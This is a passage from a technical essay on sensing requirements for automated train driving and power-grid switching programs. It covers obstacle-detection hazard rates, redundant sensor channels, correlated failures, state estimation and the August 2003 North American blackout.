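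Because of these numbers, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon would largely confine on-board perception to running on sight, which is driving slowly enough to stop within the distance one can see. On signalled lines drivers go much faster, and everyone accepts that they may not be able to stop for an obstacle. Some developers have started with slow movements. *AutomatedTrain* (Knitter, Hey and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project that aims at driverless runs between sidings and platforms, with two prototype trains.

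Detection inside the stopping distance is still useful, and the restriction goes too far if it implies otherwise. If the regional train, at 120 km/h, detects a person 240 metres ahead, it covers 67 metres before the brakes take effect and still reaches the person at 106 km/h, which will almost certainly be fatal. But if it sounds the horn at once, the person has about seven seconds to step aside. If the obstacle is a lorry, the train hits it with 22% less energy, and Lahneche and colleagues point out that even late braking makes a derailment less likely. A sensing requirement for an open line therefore needs a detection distance for warning as well as one for stopping.

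### A driver, a hazard rate or a list of objects

Engineers disagree about what makes sensing adequate. Some want the system to be as good as a human driver, some set a tolerable hazard rate, and some list the objects the system must detect at set distances.

A list is the easiest to test. The safe.trAIn project asked for a detection range of 600 metres, which by the formula above is enough to stop from just under 100 km/h. TÜV NORD, an inspection company that took part, reports that the system did not yet reach that range. But a range is only part of a requirement. Readers could disagree about whether a system that finds an adult at 600 metres nine times out of ten satisfies "detects an adult at 600 metres". The developer also has to state the required probability of detection, the clothing, the light and how many false alarms are acceptable. At ten images a second, one false alarm per million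 images would stop the train needlessly about every 28 hours of running.

Rosić argues that the list should start with the reaction each obstacle calls for, and that the detection requirement should follow from that reaction. This seems right, because a fallen tree calls for braking at the longest possible range, a person walking beside the line may need only the horn, and a plastic bag should be ignored. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, also argues for a measure made for main lines, and proposes a preliminary one for obstacle detection.

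A hazard rate would fit the rest of railway safety engineering. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned a project called ATO-Risk to derive acceptance criteria for automated driving, mainly at GoA 3 and 4. Its planned method works as follows:

1. Analysts define the function, such as protection against obstacles, and list the ways it can fail.
2. For each failure they pick an accident category from a table whose severity ratings rest on Deutsche Bahn's accident records.
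3. They score any other barrier that might prevent the accident.
4. They read the tolerable hazard rate off a matrix.

The category depends on speed. The boundaries between low, medium and high are 40 and 80 km/h, and speeds above 160 km/h need a separate argument. The method covers obstacles such as a fallen tree or a forgotten brake shoe, which fill only part of the space the train passes through. It does not cover sabotage.

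ATO-Risk used scores and tables because Germany lacks the data to estimate every parameter directly. Even a few uncertain parameters can make the calculated rate uncertain by more than a factor of ten, the width of a SIL band. The project therefore aimed for results that agree to within an order of magnitude, or at least don't differ by a statistically significant amount. This is a reason to distrust any obstacle detection target quoted to two significant figures.

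The matrix also can't say how far the train must see. ATO-Risk left that to a parallel project, ATO-Sense, which measured human drivers.

### How well drivers see

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) makes the legal case for using the driver as the reference system. The EU's common safety method requires a reference with "similar functions and interfaces", which need not be identical. The paper reports a consensus that a colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a camera-based system would need only a fairly simple comparison for each function. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has no counterpart in the eye. A developer who adds it has to justify that part in another way, such as an explicit risk estimate, so the safer design may be harder to get approved.

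The comparison requires figures for the driver, which Tagiew and Balaji collected from others' publications. The last column below gives the speed from which the regional train could still stop, calculated with the formula above.

| Object and conditions | Distance at detection | Could stop from |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m (median) | 80 km/h |
| Adult, by day in clear air | 323 m (mean; range 147 to 600 m) | 72 km/h |
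| Person, by day | 240 m (median) | 61 km/h |
| Child, by day in clear air | 186 m (mean; range 106 to 320 m) | 53 km/h |
| Person or car at night | under 60 m (median) | under 28 km/h |
| Tree, from accident records | 60 m (median; range 50 to 130 m) | 28 km/h |
| Fallen rock, from accident records | 30 m (median; range 7 to 100 m) | 19 km/h |

The figures come from German and Russian field trials and Japanese accident records, so they mix methods as well as countries. The accident records are biased towards late sightings because they leave out rocks that drivers saw in time to avoid an accident. Contrast matters as much as size. In another German trial, drivers saw a two-square-metre panel at 500 metres when it differed from its background by 8%, but saw a panel a fifth of that size beyond 750 metres when the difference was 30%. Half of the sightings also happen at shorter distances than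 the median, so a regulator who wants a safe baseline might prefer the distance that nine drivers in ten achieve.

ATO-Sense added 711 measurements from two simulators, one at the Technical University of Berlin with 18 drivers and one at the German Aerospace Center with 25. The drivers ran at 40, 100 and 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, on or near straight track. The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead. The researchers recorded reaction time, distance and time to arrival. Tagiew and Balaji consider reaction time the most informative of the three in these experiments, because the cubes appeared suddenly at a known point.

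The dataset is less useful for setting a range than its size suggests. A train at 160 km/h needs 1.5 kilometres to stop, so a cube that appears at 800 metres can't show whether a driver would have seen it early enough. The two simulators also showed the cubes at different sizes. In the Aerospace Center's simulator, the smaller cube first appeared at the size a real one would look from about 460 metres away, which probably made the task easier. Drivers knew what to look for and met up to eight cubes in about half an hour, far more obstacles than in service. Above all, the cleaned data do not include the number of cubes that drivers missed. An assessor can use the data to learn how quickly an alert driver reacts, but not how often a driver fails to react, which is needed to calculate a hazard rate.

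### What accident records imply

Lahneche and colleagues tried to measure those failures from accident data, and their analysis produced the earlier estimate that drivers avoid only about 30% of collisions in good visibility. Because near misses mostly go unrecorded, nobody knows how often obstacles appear. They therefore assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve. Under that assumption, every obstacle there causes an accident, so the accident rate equals the obstacle rate. If obstacles are equally common by day on straight track, any shortfall in accidents there must be due to drivers avoiding collisions.

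They had 921 accident records from one European region, starting in January 2022, of which 611 gave a usable time and place. Daytime running on straight track made up 41.55% of all running but only 33.72% of accidents. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

1 − (33.72 ÷ 41.55) ÷ (66.28 ÷ 58.45) = 28%

with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 40%. Over all conditions it is about 12%.

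The interval covers only sampling error, and the assumptions could move the result either way. The method counts track as curved if its radius is under 10 kilometres, which includes very gentle bends. On open ground a driver can see several hundred metres round such a bend and will sometimes stop in time, so the method undercounts obstacles and makes drivers look worse than they are. Wild animals such as deer, among the three most common categories in the data, could have the opposite effect. If they cross the line more at night, the method counts animals that were never there as ones that drivers avoided by day. The method also ignores line speed. The 28% is better than no figure, but it is too weak to be the pass mark for a machine.

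The same data show that the driver baseline is far from a hazard rate. Lahneche and colleagues estimate that each train hits a person on the track about once every one to two years, assuming it runs seven and a half hours a day. That is one collision in about 2,700 to 5,500 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the loosest that SIL 1 permits, allows one in 100,000 hours. If the limit applied to every collision with a person, the machine would have to prevent about 95 to 97% of today's collisions. It couldn't, because many people, including those who intend to die, step onto the track when the train is much too close to stop.

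A hazard rate for obstacle detection makes sense only if it counts failures to detect obstacles that the sensors could have detected in time to act. To define "could have detected", the developer again needs the list of objects and distances. In practice the three definitions work best together. The list and the stopping distance define what the train must detect, the hazard rate limits how often it may fail to, and the driver's performance sets the minimum for the machine in every condition.

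### What drivers do besides stopping for obstacles

Drivers use their sight for more than avoiding collisions, so a machine that replaces them needs more than a little sight, even though drivers often can't stop in time. Tagiew and Balaji put the share of driving tasks that involve visual perception at about 69%.

In *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), the European rail research partnership Europe's Rail evaluated 59 situations for trains at GoA 3 and 4 and consolidated them into 21 detailed use cases. Some concern people and livestock on or near the track. Others cover fire on an embankment, flooding, a broken or buckled rail, damage to the overhead wires, poor adhesion and an unusual impact or movement. The train may have to read lineside signals, slow down when visibility falls and detect that it has hit someone. Flooding and damaged wires each have separate cases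 for stopping and for passing at reduced speed, so the system has to judge how bad the flooding or damage is.

Many of these observations protect other trains. A driver who sees children beside the line, or a sagging wire over the opposite track, calls the control centre, and the signaller warns or stops other traffic. The accident records analysed by Lahneche and colleagues do not capture this benefit. A machine that matched the 28% but reported nothing could make the railway less safe.

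ATO-Risk ran into a related problem because, in a few cases, the German method's existing risk analyses for other equipment assume that staff will reduce a risk. Without staff, those analyses hold only if the new system does the same job, so each such assumption has to become a requirement on it. The project expected few major additions, because the original analysts had estimated cautiously how much staff reduce risk.

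Trackside equipment can do some of the sensing for a train. Europe's Rail includes people whom this equipment detects beyond the train's line of sight, and considers this very important for demonstrating that the complete system is safe.

### What the sensors can deliver

The research sensor set mentioned above combines several types of sensor because each type fails in different conditions. The table lists the set's main forward-looking sensors. The fog entries describe each technology in general, and the last column gives the distance at which the track leaves the sensor's view on a curve of one kilometre radius.

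| Sensor | Proposed specification | In darkness | In fog | On the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide colour camera | 12 mm lens, 61° view, range about 108 m | Depends on headlights | Loses contrast | Beyond its range |
| Long-range colour camera | 75 mm lens, 10.8° view, range up to 679 m | Depends on headlights | Loses contrast | About 190 m |
| Thermal infrared camera | Long-wave infrared, two units | Works | Copes with haze, fails in dense fog | Depends on the lens |
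| Long-range radar | 300 m, view up to 18° | Works | Hardly affected | Beyond its range |
| Lidar | Wavelengths of 850 to 1,550 nm, 10 to 30 scans a second | Works | Droplets scatter the beam | Depends on the model |

Wider sensors help with the geometry of a curve, but a cutting, a building or a row of trees blocks all of them.

The camera ranges are based on the rule of 32 pixels per metre. The long-range camera's range of 679 metres is enough to stop from about 106 km/h, so the regional train would need a longer lens, around 95 millimetres, to run at 120 km/h. That would narrow the view to about 8.5 degrees, and the track would leave it sooner on curves. Vibration distorts images from a rolling shutter, which records them row by row, while a global shutter records all rows at once. With the 10-degree camera, a tilt of 0.02 degrees during the exposure shifts the image by about four pixels,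 the width of a person at 1.5 kilometres. High resolution also takes a lot of processing, since one of these cameras can produce up to 5 gigabits of uncompressed data a second.

Lidar measures distance well by day and night, but its points spread out with range. At 0.03 degrees, the finest spacing considered for the sensor set, points are 6 centimetres apart at 110 metres and 45 centimetres apart at 860 metres, where a person might return a single column of four points. Longer wavelengths help because less of the light reaches the retina, so the manufacturer can safely use more power. Radar works in fog and can measure an object's speed directly, but a radar that resolves angles to one degree can locate an object at 300 metres only to within about 5 metres sideways, which is too coarse to tell which of two neighbouring tracks it is on.

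In a survey of 30 manufacturers, railway companies and research firms, most respondents considered both lidar and radar essential. They also rated locating an object as more important than identifying it. That is sensible for braking, since the train should stop for anything large on its own track, but the system has to identify the object to judge whether sounding the horn would help.

Night is the hardest case for the regional train, whose sample ODD allows 120 km/h in the dark if the air is clear. Headlights light up only 100 to 150 metres of track. A thermal camera with a 10-degree view and a common resolution of 640 pixels across would show a person at 860 metres as a warm spot two pixels wide. The radar's 300-metre range lets the train stop from at most 69 km/h. The permitted speed at night therefore has to come down to about 70 km/h, unless the developer can show, by calculating the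 combined hazard rate, that several weak signals add up to a reliable detection. A human driver on the same line drives at 120 km/h at night, although drivers in the German trials typically saw a person only within the last 60 metres.

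## Combining sensors to reach a tolerable hazard rate

The gap between a learned detector's performance and the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours depends on more than its error rate per image. As noted earlier, it depends on how often obstacles appear, and it also depends on how many chances the detector gets to see each one. An error rate of one image in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, can therefore make the gap look larger than it is.

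### From errors per image to failures per hour

The conversion is

hazard rate = obstacles per hour × probability of missing an obstacle throughout the approach

Suppose a train running around the clock meets an obstacle every 12 hours. A detector that misses one obstacle in a hundred then fails about 8 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, roughly 8,000 times the highest rate that SIL 3 permits. A detector that misses one in a thousand still fails at about 800 times that rate.

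Taking many images per approach may not close this gap. At 120 km/h, the regional train has to detect a person by 860 metres. If its cameras can first make out the person at 1,100 metres, it has 7.2 seconds, or 72 images at ten a second. If each image independently had a 1% chance of missing the person, the chance of all 72 missing would be 10⁻¹⁴⁴. But if whatever hides the person in one image hides them in all the others, the chance stays at 1%. It is safer to assume the second case, because successive images show the same coat against the same bushes in the same light. If one person in 500 wears something the network never recognises at that range, more images can't bring the miss rate below one in 500.

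Developers should count misses per approach. They should also count a person first detected at 500 metres as a miss for stopping, even if the train still has time to sound its horn.

### Six channels and two levels of voting

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) did this calculation for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, arguing that a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train. The regional train might face a stricter limit.

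Their building block is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree, which traces the hazard (a report of "no obstacle" when there is one) back to its possible causes. The analysis assumes that engineers have developed the hardware and software to SIL 4. That leaves hardware faults that arise in service, and obstacles that a channel fails to recognise.
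2. Test each channel to estimate the probability p that it misses an obstacle.
3. Check that the two channels fail independently. If they do, the probability that both miss is p₁ × p₂.
4. Calculate the module's hazard rate with a Markov model, which tracks the possible states of the channels and the voter. With p = 0.04 for each channel, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles. Sensor and voter faults add almost nothing.
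5. Put three modules under another voter, which stops the train unless all three agree that the line is clear. If the modules are independent, the hazard rate is λ × (p₁ × p₂)³, where λ is the number of obstacles per hour.

For λ they assumed that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours. The table applies their inputs to four designs.

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour | One missed obstacle in |
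|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 300 hours |
| One module (two channels) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,500 hours |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 540 years |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 330,000 years |

The paper lists a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but the rate in the table follows from the paper's inputs and also appears in the follow-up report.

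With cameras alone, three modules have a calculated hazard rate almost 300 times below the limit. An assessor should be suspicious of that margin, because under the same assumptions six channels that each missed one obstacle in ten would also pass, at 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The result depends far more on the channels failing independently than on how reliably any of them detects obstacles.

### How many test images a network needs

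The follow-up paper, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), works out step 2 in detail. The simple method is to show the network random images and count its misses. About 370,000 images would be enough to estimate the error probability to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence, but it would be hard to argue that they had exercised the whole network.

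They therefore divide the possible images into classes that the network treats alike, and keep drawing images until every class has come up. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the collector who buys packets until the set of cards is complete. If class i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of images is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₙx))] dx

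Their example has ten types of obstacle, at most two of them on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms. Each of these 330 error classes covers only 0.012% of images, and the formula gives 52,617 as the expected number of images needed to include every class. In simulations, 90,000 were always enough. Across five batches of that size, 450,000 images in total, the estimated share of misses was 2%, with an upper limit of 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. If an unknown class made up one image in 100,000, the chance that none of the 450,000 belonged to it would be about 1%.

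All these inputs are invented, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. Peleska and colleagues had tried their method of finding classes only on small networks for recognizing handwritten digits. The statistics also require independent images, and 450,000 frames cut from a few hundred videos would not be independent. The 2% is a share of all test images, only half of which contain an obstacle, so the network in the example misses 4% of obstacles. An applicant who put the 2% into the hazard formula would understate the rate for three modules by a factor of 64.

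An assessor who applied the rail standards alone also could not accept the table above. EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, such as a failed processor, and a gap in the training data is a systematic fault. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to UL 4600. The follow-up adds ISO 21448, a car standard for hazards that arise even when a system works as built.

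### When channels miss the same obstacle

Two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 jointly miss one in a million if they are independent. If a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, the joint probability becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse.

Channels can fail together without influencing each other. Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear in fog, that each channel independently misses one in ten of those, and that neither misses any in clear air. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their overall misses were independent, because all the misses happen in fog. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) represents correlated errors this way, as one hidden event that degrades several readings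 together. Its method keeps a set of possible states instead of one best guess. When the calculation wrongly treated the readings as independent, the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size, which made the method overly cautious but did not make it miss states. A voter that outputs only "clear" or "obstacle" lacks this protection because it can't keep extra possibilities open.

If a tenth of each channel's misses on the freight train are common to all six channels, three modules fail 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, about a million times the published figure. A single module would fail 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so the other four channels would cut the rate by only a quarter. To keep the rate within 10⁻⁷ per hour, no more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses could be common to all six.

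Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect dense fog, because successive images become identical and shapeless, and the voter then stops the train. This should work when the fog hides everything from the camera. With 300 metres of visibility, however, nearby sleepers and signals still move through the picture, while a person at 860 metres is invisible to every camera. The images look normal, so only the visibility sensors in the sample ODD would detect the problem.

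For the image processing itself, they propose to identify the pixels each channel based its answer on and to test statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still overlook the same person. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) compared image classifiers of different designs and found that pairs that shared many features tended to share errors, but that sharing few features did not guarantee few shared errors.

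A more direct test is to show both channels the same obstacles and count the joint misses. Two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles should jointly miss about 160 out of 100,000 different obstacles if they are independent, and about 530 if they share a tenth of their misses. The test can't establish whether six channels are independent, because six independent channels would be expected to produce far less than one joint miss in the whole set.

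### Whether different networks fail together

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the correlation between the errors of computer vision networks was hard to reduce below 0.5, even with separate training data and different architectures. If two channels have the same miss probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.04 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.021, so adding the second network would remove about half of the misses, compared with 96% if the errors were independent.

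Correlations are not always this high. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports less widespread correlation among image classifiers than among language models. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes grew more alike as capability rose, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If obstacle detectors behave similarly, improving every channel will reduce misses but may increase the proportion that the channels share.

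At least one rail experiment has combined several networks. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested three that mark the train's own track in camera images, using 2,328 pictures from a Norwegian line. In one scheme, a pixel counts as track if at least two networks mark it. The result matched the true track better than the best single network did in 32% of images, and was worse than the worst network in only 13 images. Voting can therefore correct errors, provided they fall in different places. In one picture, all three networks marked a stretch of track beside the correct one, and the vote removed it only because their errors differed.

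The safety evidence is weaker. Each network made between five and ten predictions that were badly wrong but fully confident. In a dark tunnel, one network detected no track, with a confidence of 1.0, while the other two detected parts of it. A voting scheme that picks the most confident network chose the wrong one. The paper doesn't report how often the networks failed together, which a hazard calculation needs. All three had the same training images and the same camera input, so they differed only in architecture, and the researchers recommend adding other training data and sensors.

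Using sensors that work on different physical principles is a better way to make failures independent. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar for this reason, and the correlation of 0.5 between vision networks does not directly apply to such a mix. But dense fog would leave the regional train with little more than its 300-metre radar, and trees on a curve block every sensor on board.

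Software can also be a common cause of failure. A detector can distinguish an obstacle from a person on the platform only if it has the train's path. If all six channels get that path from one track-finding network, an error there can make them all miss the same person on the track. The fault tree should include that network, and the developer should either duplicate it or check its output against a map.

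### The price of stopping for every alarm

Misses matter only when there is an obstacle, but a false alarm can occur in any image of a clear line, and a system processing ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. In the follow-up's example, a network raises a false alarm on 4% of clear images. If six such channels erred independently and the train braked whenever any one of them reported an obstacle, it would usually brake within the first second on a clear line.

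Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a channel to report an obstacle in several successive images. With five images, the alarm would be delayed by less than half a second, and independent errors would cause a false alarm about once in 280 hours. In practice false alarms will be more frequent, because a post that looks like a person in one image tends to look like one in the next.

Suppose each channel, after filtering, still stops the train needlessly once every 100 hours. If any one of the six can stop it, the train will stop needlessly about every 17 hours. These stops delay other trains, and hard braking can injure standing passengers.

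Peleska and colleagues suggest that majority voting would reduce stops caused by false alarms once the channels improve. If two of the three modules had to agree, a false alarm from one would no longer stop the train, but the train would also keep going if only one module detected a real person. If each channel missed 4% of obstacles and the channels were fully independent, the hazard rate would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. Each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles to bring the rate down to 10⁻⁷.

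The same trade-off arose in the track-finding experiment. Its system lowers its confidence when the three networks disagree, so that the train can slow down or stop. A stricter confidence threshold rejects more doubtful images, but above 0.8 the share of images the system could still use (its availability) fell rapidly towards zero. The researchers chose 0.56, where the curves for average quality and availability cross. This does not show that the threshold is safe, because the crossing point depends on how the two curves are scaled. A railway would have to derive the threshold from the tolerable hazard rate and then check whether availability was still high enough to run a service.

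A graded reaction makes the choice less stark. The train could sound its horn and slow down when one module reports a person, and brake fully to a stop only when two modules agree. If the first report comes at 1,100 metres, the regional train can slow from 120 to 60 km/h with more than 400 metres left, and then needs only 230 metres to stop. By then the person looks about two and a half times as wide in the image, which gives the other modules a better chance to confirm the report or rule it out.

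## Setting the sensing requirement for a power grid

Almost anything can turn up on a railway line, but a power grid's owner has a plan of every line, transformer and generator. The line-switching program has to find out the grid's electrical state, meaning the voltage at each substation and the power on each line. Meters cover only part of the network and each is slightly wrong, so control-room software calculates the most likely state from the available readings, a process called state estimation. Engineers can test mathematically whether the measurements are enough to determine the state, but they have no comparable test for obstacle detection.

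### What a set of meters can determine

Power flows along a line because the alternating voltage at one end runs slightly ahead of the voltage at the other. The voltage angle, θ, measures how far ahead or behind each substation is. In a common simplified model, the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends, divided by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Anyone who knows all the angles can therefore calculate every flow. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the standard form of this model:

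z = Hx + e

Here z lists the readings, x the unknown angles and e the meter errors. Each row of the matrix H describes how one reading depends on the angles. The grid is observable if H has full column rank, which means that two different sets of angles never produce the same error-free readings.

Take three substations, which engineers call buses, joined in a triangle by lines with a reactance of 1. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero, and one unit of power is 1,000 megawatts. The three flows are

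P12 = −θ2, P13 = −θ3, P23 = θ2 − θ3

If θ2 is −0.3 and θ3 is −0.5, then 300 megawatts flow from bus 1 to bus 2, 500 from bus 1 to bus 3, and 200 from bus 2 to bus 3.

With a meter on line 1–2 alone, the operator learns θ2 but nothing about θ3. H has two columns but a rank of 1, so the grid is not observable. A second meter, on line 1–3, supplies θ3, and the software can then calculate the 200 megawatts on the unmetered line. But if the second meter wrongly reads 440, the software calculates 140 for the unmetered line with no sign of an error, because for any two readings there is a pair of angles that fits them exactly.

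A third meter, on line 2–3, adds a check, since P12 + P23 must equal P13. Readings of 300 for P12, 440 for P13 and 200 for P23 miss this by 60 megawatts. The software then picks the angles that minimise the squared differences between readings and calculated flows, giving more weight to more accurate meters. If all three are equally accurate, the calculated flows are 280, 460 and 180, and each differs from its reading by 20 megawatts, a difference called the residual. A 60-megawatt error on any one of the three meters could produce these residuals, so the operator knows that a reading is wrong but not which one.

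The software needs a fourth meter to identify the false reading. Suppose this meter measures the demand at bus 3, which is 700 megawatts. The remaining three readings agree perfectly only when the software leaves out the false 440.

Small errors can still go undetected. The usual test divides each squared residual by the variance of its meter, adds up the results and flags the data if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of readings minus the number of unknowns (*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, 2026). Three meters on the triangle leave one degree of freedom, so the threshold is 6.6 if the operator accepts false flags 1% of the time. The false 440 reading gives a total of 12 and fails the test if the meters have a standard error of 10 megawatts,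 but it gives a total of 3 and passes if the standard error is 20 megawatts.

### Errors that no residual can reveal

Some errors pass this test at any size. Let x̂ be the estimated state, and add to the readings an error of the form a = Hc, where c is any shift in the angles. The best-fitting state moves by exactly c, and the residuals become

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before. On the triangle, a shift of 0.1 in θ3 changes the three flow readings from 300, 500 and 200 to 300, 400 and 100. The loop check still works out, since 300 + 100 = 400. If line 1–3 can carry 450 megawatts, the operator sees 50 to spare on a line that is 50 over its limit.

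Researchers mostly study such errors as deliberate attacks, in which an intruder who knows the network alters several meters together. Real grids follow nonlinear equations rather than the simplified model, which gives the operator some protection. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) reports that an attacker who relies on the simplified model is more likely to trigger the check, but one who knows the estimated state can avoid it. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) likewise concludes, using the full equations, that no residual test can flag false readings from a single snapshot if they describe another possible state of the grid.

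An accident can have the same effect. If a data link freezes and every reading stays at its value from ten minutes ago, the readings fit the model as well as they did when they were fresh, because they still describe a real earlier state of the grid. Readings also fit the simplified model if a software fault scales them all down by 10%. The residual test checks whether the readings agree with each other, so an assessor shouldn't accept a pass as proof that they are true.

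Other checks can help. Time stamps expose frozen data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* describes a test that compares the estimated state with the states the grid normally occupies. But an unusual state can be genuine, and that is when the operator most needs to see it. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* added loop checks like the one on the triangle to a learned detector. In simulations of grids with 14 to 118 buses, the combined detector separated normal readings from manipulated ones better than one that learned from data alone. However, the simulated attackers had inferred the network from data. Loop checks can't detect an error of exactly the form Hc, because it satisfies every loop.

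More meters make such an error harder to produce. On the triangle with four meters, an attacker using the false readings above must also lower the demand reading from 700 to 500, altering three meters instead of two.

### The blackout of August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history cut off more than 61,800 megawatts of demand in the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the region's reliability coordinator, which watches for dangers across several utilities. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs how both organizations lost track of the grid's condition.

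| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | A 230-kilovolt line is out of service | MISO's software still counts the line as in service, and its state estimate has too large an error |
| 13:07 | | An analyst has corrected the line's status and obtains valid results, but forgets to turn the five-minute automatic runs back on |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line touches a tree and trips | MISO's software doesn't register the loss |
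| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls soon after its last valid alarm |
| 14:40 | | MISO notices that the estimator isn't running and restarts it, but it can't find a solution |
| 14:54 | | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips | FirstEnergy gets no alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips | FirstEnergy gets no alarm |
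| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and trips for good | MISO obtains a valid contingency analysis again |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | MISO's tools have been fully automatic again for two minutes |

MISO's estimator was using the wrong matrix H, which changes whenever a line goes in or out of service. On the triangle, if line 1–3 is open, the meters read 800, 0 and 700 megawatts. In a model that still includes the line, the first and last readings should add up to the second, so no set of angles comes close to fitting them. MISO could tell from the mismatch that something was wrong, but finding the cause took much longer because the estimator did not yet receive the status of either missing line automatically. When an engineer suspected Stuart–Atlanta at 15:09, an operator mistakenly said that it was in service, and they cleared this up only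 after phoning the neighbouring coordinator about 20 minutes later. The loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and contributed to the blackout only by disabling the estimator.

FirstEnergy's meters were working, and its computers kept collecting valid data and sending them to MISO and others. But the alarm program had stalled on a single event, and new data overflowed its memory. When the main server failed, the system moved the stalled program to the backup server, which then failed as well. A backup that runs the same software can fail from the same fault, as can six identical cameras on a train. The computer staff received automatic pages but didn't tell the operators. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, although the alarms were still frozen.

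Because no alarms sounded, the operators assumed the grid was fine. When a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly tripped at 14:27, they dismissed the report because they had no alarm for it. Paper charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid value as a flat line. MISO received the breaker signals from Harding–Chamberlin, but its display showed them as breaker changes, not as a lost line. MISO discovered the loss that evening.

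Better information would have given the operators time to act. The investigators simulated more than 800 possible losses and found that, just before 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of them. After the Harding–Chamberlin line went out of service, an hour before the cascade, two of those losses would have loaded other lines beyond their emergency ratings. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

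A switching program that read FirstEnergy's measurements directly wouldn't have needed the alarms. But in MISO's position, it would have had plenty of readings and no valid estimate of the grid's state to act on. The sensing requirement for such a program therefore has to cover everything from the meter to that estimate, including the status of other companies' lines.

### What the rules demand

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets out the main monitoring duties of a transmission operator in standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*:

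- It must monitor the equipment in its own area, and obtain the status, voltages and flows of outside equipment that it has identified as necessary.
- It must ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes, as mentioned earlier.
- Its main control centre must have redundant data exchange over separate routes. It must test the redundancy at least every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if a test fails.
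- It must tell its reliability coordinator about planned outages of monitoring equipment, and about unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more.

MISO went 154 minutes without a valid contingency analysis in 2003, which would break the second rule's 30-minute limit today. But even within that limit, an operator who had assessed the grid at 15:05, just before Harding–Chamberlin tripped, could have waited until 15:35, by which time two lines were out. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. Both intervals suit people who watch the grid continuously between assessments, but a program that can switch a line at any moment needs a fresh estimate before each action.

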